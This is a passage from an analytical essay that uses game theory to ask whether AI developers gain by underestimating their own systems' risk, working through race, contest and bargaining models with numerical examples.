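"Some degree" may be positive or negative. A family that runs from pessimism through accuracy to optimism satisfies the theorem even if only pessimism is advantageous. So the theorem gives a reason to expect that perfect accuracy is seldom the most advantageous belief, but not that the best error is optimistic.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs are smooth, that actions vary continuously, and that the equilibrium lies away from the extremes of what players can do. Heifetz and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for pure-strategy equilibria in games with a finite list of actions. Race-or-pause is such a game, which is why only a large error clearly helped in the Chicken example. A real race resembles the smooth version more closely if developers can make small, visible adjustments to their speed than if they face a few large decisions, such as whether to start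 a training run.

The theorem also leaves a gap for infinitely repeated games. These games usually have so many equilibria that a slight bias might move the players to any of several others, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Two companies that watch each other for years are in something closer to a repeated game than a single choice of speed.

A biased belief also pays only if opponents can see the bias, though they need not see it perfectly. In a version of Heifetz and colleagues' Cournot example, players see each other's bias with some bounded error, and accurate beliefs still do not come to dominate. In their companion paper, the bias that survives shrinks as opponents observe it less often, and disappears if they never do.

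Both papers also include an evolutionary model. Players meet in pairs, those with higher true payoffs multiply or attract imitators, and over time the population moves away from accurate perception. In the Cournot example it converges on moderate optimism, because extreme optimists choose actions too far from their best replies. Heifetz and colleagues offer this as one reason people hold on to beliefs that the evidence contradicts. For companies, the equivalent would be investors and new entrants copying the most successful developers.

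That mechanism is a poor guide to a race that could end in a global disaster. Selection works through differences in success, and a disaster that strikes everyone leaves none. Bold developers look more successful until the disaster happens, and afterward there may be nobody left to imitate them. An evolutionary argument can therefore explain why a field would come to consist mostly of optimists without showing that optimism benefits them once the true risk is counted.

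*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises a different objection. It concerns preferences such as altruism and spite, but the logic seems to apply here too. If a population has settled on behaviour that is bad for everyone, newcomers can imitate that behaviour when they meet an ordinary member and cooperate when they meet each other. In the Cournot speed example, such newcomers would get 11.52 against ordinary optimists and 18 against each other, if both held to a speed of 3, so they would spread. The paper adds that these strategies differ in their complexity costs, meaning the effort of learning and carrying them out, and that this may affect whether they can take hold.

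### Beliefs about the rival and beliefs about one's own system

In Heller and Winter's model, each player has a rule that turns the opponent's actual behaviour into a perceived one, and the player plays a best reply to what it perceives. Roughly, the two rules form a biased-belief equilibrium if neither player could raise its true payoff by switching to a different rule.

One of their examples is the speed game in different units. Two firms each produce a third of the market's capacity and earn 1/9. If one firm is convinced that the other will produce nothing, it produces one half, the other cuts back to one quarter, and the mistaken firm earns 1/8. Multiplying the quantities by 12 and the payoffs by 144 gives the speeds of 4, 6 and 3 and the payoffs of 16 and 18 from the table. A developer that wrongly expects its rival to stand still therefore gains exactly as much as one that underestimates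 the damage from its own system by half.

Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking, which they define as believing the opponent's behaviour to be more favourable than it is, occurs in equilibrium under both substitutes and complements, except where a player is already at the limit of what it can do. This is compatible with the sign rule, which favours pessimism under complements, because that rule concerns a developer's beliefs about its own safety rather than about its rival. In a race, wishful thinking about the rival means expecting it to go slower than it will. Under substitutes, a developer that expects a slow rival speeds up, and the rival gives way. Under complements, the developer slows down, and the rival does too. Wishful thinking about the rival therefore helps the developer in both cases, whereas optimism about its own safety always makes it speed up, which helps only under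 substitutes.

Their two main examples also show that shared delusion can either lower or raise both players' payoffs. In the Cournot game, more wishful thinking on both sides lowers both payoffs, although the more deluded player does better than the other. In a price-setting game between two firms, which has strategic complements, it raises both payoffs, but the more deluded player does worse than the other. In one numerical example of the price-setting game, firms with accurate beliefs each charge 1 and earn a half. If each firm instead believes the other charges 3, both charge 2 and earn 1 each. Heller and Winter conclude that cooperation should be easier under strategic complements, and they cite a 2009 laboratory study by Potters and Suetens that found considerably more cooperation in such games.

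Pessimism about the opponent helps in a third class of games, where one side responds to a faster opponent by speeding up and the other by slowing down. Contests between a favourite and an underdog often have this form. A favourite that overestimates the underdog tries harder, which discourages the underdog. If the underdog overestimates the favourite, it tries less hard and the favourite relaxes.

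A rival can also protect itself by refusing to react. Heller and Winter prove that any ordinary Nash equilibrium survives if both players hold rigid beliefs, meaning that each is correct about what the other normally does and ignores signs that it is about to do something else. In the speed example, suppose the rival stays at 4 no matter what. An optimist with t = 3 then goes at 5.5 and gets 13.75, less than the 16 it would have got by being accurate. The rival gets 10, more than the 9 it would have got by giving way.

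A belief about the rival still differs from a belief about one's own safety. If a player has a dominant action, no belief about the opponent gives it a reason to choose another, which explains Heller and Winter's result for games with dominant actions. But a developer's belief about its own safety changes the payoffs it thinks it faces, so it can make a bad action look dominant.

In the race-or-pause game with W and L at 10 and D at 40, suppose the true risk is 30% for a lone builder and 50% if both race. For a developer with accurate payoffs, pausing is dominant because it yields 0 rather than −5 if the rival pauses, and −19 rather than −20 if the rival races. Now suppose the developer puts its own risk at 10% when building alone and 20% in a contested race, but judges its rival correctly. If the rival pauses, it expects 5 from racing and 0 from pausing. If the rival races, it expects −12.5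 from racing and −19 from pausing. Racing now looks dominant, so the developer races.

The optimistic developer's rival, which assesses safety accurately, pauses as it would have done anyway. The optimism therefore doesn't change the rival's choice, and the optimist's true payoff drops from 0 to −5 while its rival's drops from 0 to −19. An equilibrium theory of beliefs would rule this error out because the developer would do better without it, but real developers' beliefs need not come from a process that removes unprofitable ones.

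### Contests and rules of thumb

Most formal work on overconfidence in conflict concerns strength rather than safety. In Johnson and Fowler's model, players follow a rule of thumb and somewhat misjudge each other's strength. If only one player claims the prize, that player gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both suffer losses, and the stronger one wins the prize.

The earlier thresholds of 3/2 and 1/3 for the ratio of the prize to the cost of conflict come from a simple version of the model in which everyone misjudges a rival by the same amount, up or down. When the ratio lies between those thresholds, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can persist, and accurate ones can survive only if the misjudgements are small. In a second version, where errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence prevails above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence below it.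 That threshold stays the same when a third player is added, but falls to 0.45 if the winner bears only a fifth of the cost of conflict.

Johnson and Fowler also find that the most successful bias grows with uncertainty about rivals. They predict that overconfidence will be especially common where, for example, technologies are new and complex, and warn that it is also most dangerous there.

Advanced AI fits that description, but the ratio is hard to apply to it. In the Chicken example, the prize is 10, and a contested race carries a 40% chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 16. The ratio is about 0.63, just under the 0.7 line, so the bell-curve version would favour underconfidence. If the prize also counts only when there is no disaster, the ratio drops below 0.4. Even these calculations assume too close a match between the model and an AI race. The model treats backing down as safe,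 because losses arise only when both sides make a claim. But a lone AI builder can cause a disaster that also harms the developer that stood aside.

Contest models replace the rule of thumb with a calculation. In the simplest kind, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 16 and a unit of effort costs 1. Two equal players then each put in 4 and expect a net payoff of 4. If one is known to be set on putting in 5, its rival reduces its effort only to 3.94, and the first player's payoff falls to 3.94. If one is known to be set on putting in 3, the rival also reduces its effort very slightly, and the first player's payoff falls to 3.93. So neither bias helps when the players are equal. This is one of the rare exceptions to the theorem about almost every game, because at the equilibrium a small change in one side's effort has no first-order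 effect on the other's.

The exception disappears when one player is ahead. A favourite gains by committing to more effort and an underdog by committing to less, since each of these makes the other side ease off. By the sign rule, optimism about the return to effort should therefore help the favourite, and pessimism should help the underdog. But in some contests, such as those studied by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, overconfidence doesn't always raise effort. Somebody also wins the prize in all these contests, so none of them includes an outcome in which everyone loses it.

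### When the damage falls on everyone

A shared disaster can be added to the speed example with one change. So far, each unit of speed has done damage of 6 to the developer that chose it. Let it now do the same damage to the rival as well, so that the payoff is

u_i = x_i(18 − x_i − x_j) − 6(x_i + x_j)

A developer can't control the damage its rival causes, so this addition doesn't change anyone's best reply. The speeds therefore stay the same, but the payoffs change.

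| Beliefs | Speeds | True payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 4 and 4 | −8 and −8 |
| One ignores the danger, one accurate | 8 and 2 | 4 and −44 |
| Both ignore the danger | 6 and 6 | −36 and −36 |

When the damage was private, ignoring it completely earned a lone optimist nothing. When the damage is shared, ignoring it completely raises the optimist's payoff by 12, more than any smaller error would. The optimist now benefits more when its rival slows down, because the rival leaves more of the prize and also does less damage. If both developers choose their beliefs strategically, both end up ignoring the danger entirely, and each loses 28 compared with a race between accurate developers. Their combined loss from optimism is far larger than it was when the damage was private.

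In this version, damage accumulates with speed, whereas an all-or-nothing catastrophe also wipes out whatever the developer would otherwise have had. Suppose the developer's payoff is −40 if a disaster occurs and 5 if none does. Each percentage point of risk it adds then lowers its expected payoff by 0.45. If its rival speeds up and the payoff without a disaster falls to −5, the same point lowers the expected payoff by only 0.35. With less to lose, the developer has a reason to take more risk in response to a faster rival, which pushes speeds toward being complements. Competition for the prize may still push them toward being substitutes, and which force is stronger varies across formal models of AI races.

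## What the formal models of AI races imply

In nearly all formal models of AI races, the developers know the true risk. But the models also describe how a rival reacts when a developer goes faster, which is enough to work out the effect of misjudging safety. None of the papers below includes a developer that underestimates the danger of its own system, so every calculation with such a developer is an addition to the published model.

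*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism in this literature. The models differ more in how a rival responds when one developer cuts safety further than a developer with an accurate self-assessment would.

### Cutting safety to win

Several models of AI races build on one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes it, each developer has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance is x − s, and the developer with the highest performance wins outright. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

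The model also has a measure of rivalry called enmity, e. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same measure. In its formula, two evenly matched developers with e = 0.5 each have an expected payoff equal to three-quarters of the level of safety that results from the race, so a general drop in safety lowers both payoffs.

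Suppose both developers know that one of them leads by Δ, and each chooses a safety level, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The laggard can win only by choosing a level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, undercutting gives the laggard an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. Losing gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the payoff it loses when its rival wins safely. Undercutting is better for the laggard when s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't go above that level without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. In this model, a developer that cuts its safety gives its rival a reason to cut too.

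Now let the laggard be an optimist that puts its own risk at half its true size but judges the leader correctly. At e = 0.5, the leader's safe win is worth 0.5s to it. Undercutting appears to be worth 0.4 + 0.5s, which is always more. The leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.2, where the laggard can't overtake it even with no safety at all. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, the leader's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the optimist's true payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.1. (The comparison is with the safest outcome that two accurate developers can sustain. They may already be doing worse.)

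Optimism in the leader, by contrast, has no effect as long as the leader still sees some risk, because it already chooses the highest safety level that lets it win.

### When developers don't know where they stand

The best-known result of the 2016 model is that, if the developers are rivalrous enough, the race becomes more dangerous as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Solving the model for two developers with e = 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shows why. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can keep a safety level only as large as its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster is 67%.

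Emery and colleagues attribute this result partly to the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees a win. They add a measure of how decisive a lead is, which is low when luck matters a lot. Knowing rivals' capabilities then has two opposing effects. Developers that learn they are close together cut corners, and those that learn they are far apart compete less. When a lead is moderately decisive, the second effect is often stronger, so making capabilities public makes the race safer.

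Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as a historical example. Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues worried until after the Trinity test. Emery and colleagues attribute the preference for development over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Misjudging a rival's progress can therefore lead to the same haste as misjudging one's own safety.

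Optimism also does harm in the case above in which neither developer knows its capability. If one developer estimates its own risk at about three-quarters of the true level, it cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.35. Its accurate rival is then less likely to win, so it benefits less from its own safety and cuts it to 0.45. The optimist wins about 60% of the time, but its true payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The rival's payoff falls to 0.18, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 61%.

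In the 2016 model, only the winner's system can cause the disaster. Emery and colleagues also relax this assumption, making the overall risk depend on a weighted sum of every developer's safety. They find that the race gets more dangerous as the losers' share of the weight grows. Losers tend to be developers that were behind and cut more corners, and each developer is tempted to rely on the others' safety work.

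A rival in that situation probably wouldn't make up for an optimist's carelessness, though the danger from a losing system does weaken its incentive to match the optimist's safety cuts. In an even race at full enmity, where the odds of winning depend smoothly on the difference in performance, the rival matches half of any small cut if only the winner's safety counts. It matches a third if the winner's safety has three-quarters of the weight, and doesn't react if both count equally. It would add safety only if the loser's safety mattered more than the winner's, which is hard to believe of a race between two developers.

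### A fixed budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the same industry resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. Development then goes faster, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

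The result most relevant to optimism is that a firm can sometimes benefit by credibly committing to slower, safer development, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work. Competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all the firms better off. Optimism instead commits a developer to speed, and rivals who would match a slowdown can be expected to speed up as well.

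A small example has the same trade-off, though it is not the researchers' own model. Two developers each divide their resources between speed and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of their total speed. If it wins, the probability of disaster equals the share of its resources it put into speed. Each developer values its own safe win at 10, its rival's safe win at 0, and a disaster at −10, whoever causes it. The rival always assesses safety accurately and chooses its best reply.

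| Developer's type | Its share for speed | Rival's share for speed | Its true payoff | Rival's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to caution | 15% | 18% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Accurate | 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Optimistic | 30% | 23% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 27% |

The optimist in the last row estimates its own risk at about 63% of its true level. It is more likely to win than its rival, but a win is worth less because its system is more dangerous. By the sign rule of the previous section, pessimism is an advantage in this race. A developer that overestimated its own risk by the right amount would reach the outcome in the first row without having to promise anything.

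Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, their expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. For the same reason, racing was the best reply to a rival who races in the Stag Hunt.

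More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical market size. UChicago Harris notes that when there are few firms, more resources may improve safety, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a more extreme case, a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as quickly as possible even though the projected value is negative. An optimistic firm gains nothing there by appearing determined, because its rival is already deploying as fast as it can. Optimism could still do damage by weakening the deterrent the paper proposes, which is private liability. The paper reasons that a leader who is deeply uncertain about how badly its system might behave cannot safely dismiss the worst outcomes. A developer convinced that its system is safe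 would dismiss them, so the prospect of being sued would worry it less.

### Getting ahead of safety research

Most of the models above treat the race as a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once that firm passes this level, both firms face a constant risk per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

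A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If the two firms keep level, their profits grow at rate α − β for each unit of capability they both add. The firms can race forever, which makes profits grow faster, or they can remove the danger by pacing, which here means advancing together exactly as fast as safety research.

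Suppose for simplicity that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. With a discount rate of r, and starting level with each other and with safety research, each firm gets these payoffs per unit of current profit:

- Both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- Both race forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs for λ. Below the lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more than pacing. A firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace can hold. Between the lower cutoff and the upper one, (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would rather pause for a while even if its rival never pauses.

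In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. The hazard rises as capability pulls ahead of safety, but it has the same effect on the value of racing as a constant hazard of 0.9, so racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms prefer to pace, but only if the other does. If a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340 instead of 0.345. A temporary slowdown that the rival doesn't match therefore isn't worthwhile.

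Suppose one firm estimates the hazard from its own system at 0.4 when it is actually 0.9. It expects a payoff of 1/2.4, or about 0.417, from racing and 0.4 from pacing. The error has moved its estimate across the lower cutoff, so it races. Its accurate rival cannot make the world safer by slowing down, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, which will be the optimist. Slowing down would only reduce the rival's profit, so it races too, and both firms end up with 0.345. Instead of staying safe indefinitely, they race until a disaster, which is certain to happen eventually.

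This conclusion also holds if the true hazard is above the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm with a lead might pause, but a firm that is level with an optimist has no lead to give up, so both race and each gets about 0.31. If the optimist starts out behind, the leader may pause and let it catch up, but it would do the same for an accurate follower. Optimism doesn't gain the follower a larger concession, and it prevents the pacing that would have come afterward. If the true hazard is below 0.5, both firms race anyway, so optimism has no effect.

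Optimism about the speed of safety research is helpful in this model. Suppose a firm judges the hazard correctly at 0.4 but thinks safety research is moving at 0.75, when it is moving at 0.5. It then values pacing at 1/2.25, or about 0.444, which is more than the 0.417 it expects from racing. The firm thinks it gives up little by pacing because it expects safety research to go well, whereas a firm that believes the system is already safe sees no point in pacing. Public statements that "safety is going well" could express either belief.

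#### Hidden capabilities

Firms know more about their own unreleased systems than their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between building a system and deploying it, with rivals learning of the system only at deployment. A longer lag lets a firm that stops pacing build a larger lead before rivals can respond. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough.

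With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add a unit of capability. A firm that estimates the hazard at 0.7 would still pace if its rival could see everything, because 0.7 is above the lower cutoff of 0.5, but it would pace only up to a lag of about 0.20. If the actual lag is 0.4, two firms with accurate estimates can keep pacing, but this mildly optimistic firm secretly speeds up. Its true payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.39. The rival finds out too late, and its payoff falls from 0.40 to about 0.27.

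Secrecy thus makes smaller errors matter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems. In this example, making the optimist's speed visible would be enough to keep it pacing, even if the evaluator didn't correct its view of the risk.

### A rival that may never stop

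Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent. Each firm advances at the same speed until it stops, then keeps earning profits from the technology it has. The disaster hazard depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, perfectly rational firms may race as far as an over-optimistic firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival has just frozen its technology, but no further. In the simplest case, profits grow at rate α with a firm's own technology and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches α, because beyond that point the added danger would outweigh the added profit.

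An optimistic firm stops later. Suppose α is 0.5, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of time. Two firms that assess the hazard accurately stop after about 2.3 units, with a 53% total risk of disaster. If one firm sees only half the true hazard, it continues for 4 units. Its accurate rival also continues, because stopping would put it behind without ending the danger the optimist creates. The total risk rises to 86%, and both firms' true payoffs fall.

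The picture is more complicated when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard stays at 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the discount rate is 0.1. The hazard is already above α, so both firms should stop immediately if each expects the other to. Per unit of current profit, their formulas give these values:

| What happens | Value to the firm |
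|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The firm races on alone after its rival has stopped | 1.67 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Even so, racing forever can be an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first has to wait, with its technology frozen, until its rival notices and stops too. In the example, this wait outweighs the benefit of stopping if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. For a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.6, the critical delay falls to 7. A firm that estimates it below 0.5 never wants to stop.

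Fudenberg and Koh let each firm in their model suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. They don't describe this type as an optimist, but a strong enough optimist behaves the same way, so their results also show how a rational firm responds when it suspects that its rival is that optimistic.

When the average delay is 2, even a strong suspicion that the rival will never stop doesn't necessarily start a race. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster only if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17% (both thresholds converted from odds), the firms may either race or stop together. Above 17%, rational firms can still stop at once, and the probability that two rational firms race forever has a ceiling. If the chance of a never-stopping rival is 10%, that ceiling is about 0.05%.

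A rational firm stops even though it might have misjudged its rival, because it loses little by stopping alone compared with what it gains if the rival stops too. If the rival never stops, the firm gets 0.74 instead of 1.18. If the rival is rational and stops at the same time, the firm gets 10, compared with about 5.5 if it had waited for confirmation before stopping. In the earlier section's Stag Hunt, a 42% chance that the other side would race was enough to make an accurate developer race too, but the difference between mutual restraint and a mutual race was much smaller there.

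Quicker detection does not always help either. At one low level of trust in their example (about an 8% chance that the other firm is rational), shortening the average detection delay to less than about 2.3 units prevents the firms from stopping together, because each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop. Stopping together becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

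None of this makes optimism advantageous. If the rival is certain that it faces an optimist, it races too, and both get 1.18. If it only suspects optimism, it may stop, which is what an optimist would need in Chicken. But a rival's concession helps a developer only if the developer can use it at a tolerable risk. Here the hazard is too high, so the optimist who races on alone gets a true payoff of 1.67, when it would have got 10 by stopping.

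#### Two changes to the model

Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider two changes that could alter this conclusion. In one, the danger persists after both firms have stopped, as it might if using existing systems were itself hazardous. The length of the race then depends on how fast the hazard is growing relative to its current size. A firm that already faces a high risk has less to lose from adding to it, so a uniform rise in the hazard makes the race longer.

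Optimism can therefore shorten or lengthen such a race, depending on the form of the error. In the model, a firm stops when α falls to the hazard's growth per unit of time divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the true hazard is 0.4 and growing by 0.2 per unit of time, with a discount rate of 0.1, so the true ratio is 0.4. A firm that underestimates the hazard by a constant 0.2 calculates a ratio of 0.67 and is more willing to stop. If it instead thinks both the hazard and its growth are half their true size, it calculates a ratio of 0.33 and is less willing to stop.

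In the other variation, both firms' technologies add to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that a firm that stops would then lower the hazard its rival faces, which might embolden the rival to race for longer. If so, an optimist that keeps going would raise the hazard for its rival, which might stop sooner. That would bring the race closer to Chicken, but the optimist would benefit only if it gained more from its rival's early exit than it lost by running too much risk itself.

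### Letting the optimist go first

A rival may also hold back to let another firm test the technology first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when competing firms deploy an AI system whose safety is uncertain. If going first brings a large enough advantage, firms deploy too early. This race to the bottom is more likely when their technologies are closely related. But firms may also delay, because each would like to learn from the other's deployment without taking the risk itself.

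Suppose two firms have essentially the same technology, and there is a 30% chance that it is unsafe. If the first firm to launch fails because the technology is unsafe, it loses 12, and the other firm sees the failure, stays out and gets 0. If the launch succeeds, the first firm gets 8 and the follower gets 6. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The expected payoff is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2 for going first and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 for following, so a firm that estimates the risk accurately would rather follow.

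An optimistic firm that puts the risk at 10% expects a payoff of 6 from launching first and 5.4 from following, so it launches. Its rival prefers to wait. If both launched together and a success brought each 7, the rival would expect only 1.3. As in Chicken, one firm moves ahead and the other holds back, but here the firm that holds back ends up in the better position.

Whether the optimist loses by launching depends on what would have happened otherwise. If both firms would have waited indefinitely, the launch raises the optimist's payoff from 0 to 2 and its rival's from 0 to 4.2. If the rival would eventually have lost patience and launched first, the optimist gets 2 instead of 4.2. A large enough prize for the first mover would make both firms rush. If it were 14 instead of 8, going first would be worth 6.2 even to a firm that assessed safety accurately.

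An outside observer could easily mistake a rival that is waiting to see the result of a launch for one that has been intimidated. The difference shows after a successful launch, when the waiting rival enters the market. Waiting, unlike intimidation, also depends on the harm being limited to the firm that fails, because a rival can learn from a competitor's failure only if it survives unharmed. If the failure would be a disaster for everyone, going second offers no protection, and this reason for welcoming an optimist largely disappears.

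### The models side by side

The table shows what happens when one developer underestimates its own risk and its rival's assessment is accurate. The way the developers compete is taken from the published models, and the last column follows from the calculations above.

| Model | Accurate rival's reply to a faster developer | Effect of optimism on the optimist's true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Cuts its safety | Hurts a laggard, or a developer that doesn't know where it stands; does nothing for a leader whose lead is public |
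| Emery and colleagues | Cuts its safety if the winner's safety matters most | Hurts |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Shifts resources to speed | Hurts |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | In the "suicide region", deploys as fast as it can anyway | Does nothing to the rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Races if the two are level | Does nothing when the true hazard is below the lower cutoff; hurts above it if the firms would otherwise have paced |
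| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Keeps going while it expects the other to, but may stop if it only suspects optimism | Hurts in both cases; might help if both firms' technologies add to the danger |
| Choi and colleagues | May wait for the result | Helps if nobody would otherwise have gone first; hurts if the rival would have |

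## Optimism in bargaining over a slowdown

Optimism rarely helped a developer in the race models, mostly because both sides ended up racing. That changes if the two developers can negotiate a slowdown. Each one's readiness to race then affects the terms, even if neither races, and an optimist is readier to race than a developer that judges its own safety accurately.

### Holding out for a larger share

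A slowdown agreement reduces the danger, and the two sides have to divide the benefit. They might do this by agreeing on how much each slows down, how much computing power each may use, or who gets access to the resulting systems. A side's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks fail and the race continues. Neither side will accept a deal that gives it less than it expects to get from racing.

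Economists often predict the division with the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs (what each would get without a deal). If the sides can divide the benefit freely, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in all and failure gives each side 2. That leaves 6 to split, so each side gets 2 + 3 = 5. Now suppose one developer believes that failure would give it 2 + b, and its rival knows this. Only 6 − b seems to be left over, and the developer's share is

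2 + b + (6 − b)/2 = 5 + b/2

With b = 4, the developer gets 7 and its rival gets 3. With b = 6, the developer gets 8 and the rival gets 2, which is what the rival would get from failure. Above 6, no deal can satisfy both. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2010) uses the term "contract zone" for the set of deals that both sides prefer to failure, and excessive optimism can leave this zone empty.

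The error b can come from a developer's view of its own safety. Suppose a safe win in the race is worth 20, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster costs each side 30. Each developer is equally likely to win, and the winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 to each. A developer that puts its own risk at x but judges its rival's system correctly expects 7 − 25x, so b = 4 if it believes its own risk is 4%. Complete confidence in its own system would raise b only to 5, because the developer still fears losing to a dangerous rival, so one developer's optimism about its own system cannot make a deal impossible in this example.

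If both developers have b = 4, however, each insists on at least 6. The agreement is worth only 10, so the talks fail and each gets 2. Two optimistic developers still reach a deal as long as their errors add up to no more than 6, and each one's share then depends on how much larger its error is than its rival's.

| Developer's error | Rival's error | Developer's true payoff | Rival's true payoff |
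|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The most profitable error is the largest one that still allows a deal, which makes it risky. A developer with b = 6 gets 8 when bargaining with an accurate rival, but only 2 with a rival whose error is 1.

Optimism can carry little risk in bargaining because the developer never has to act on it. In the Chicken example, the optimist gained by building alone and running a real risk of disaster. Here, its false belief improves its terms in an agreement that prevents the race. But if the optimist takes its larger share as permission to build faster, the agreement gives the most freedom to the developer that most underestimates the danger, and the total benefit may be less than 10.

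### The dispute over mutual optimism and war

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether optimism on both sides causes wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows how this could happen with two states that must divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy both.

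Fearon doesn't think this explains war between rational states. Only one probability of victory can be true, so the two states should realise that some deal would be better for both, and they could share information to find it. An explanation therefore has to include what stops them, which Fearon argues is that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength and willingness to fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) go further in *Mutual Optimism and War* and argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. In their dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Bob would refuse to play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, Alice can at best tie with a 4. Both therefore refuse to play with a 4. By the same reasoning they refuse with a 5, and then with a 6, because two sixes would tie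 and they would still pay the fee. Two rational states should likewise treat an opponent's willingness to fight as evidence about its strength.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes that both sides know war is wasteful, that war happens only if both choose it, and that either can obtain a settlement instead. It also assumes a common prior, so the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The result still holds under some lapses in reasoning, such as ignoring bad news. Fey and Ramsay accept that war may be possible if the sides start with different beliefs for reasons other than different information.

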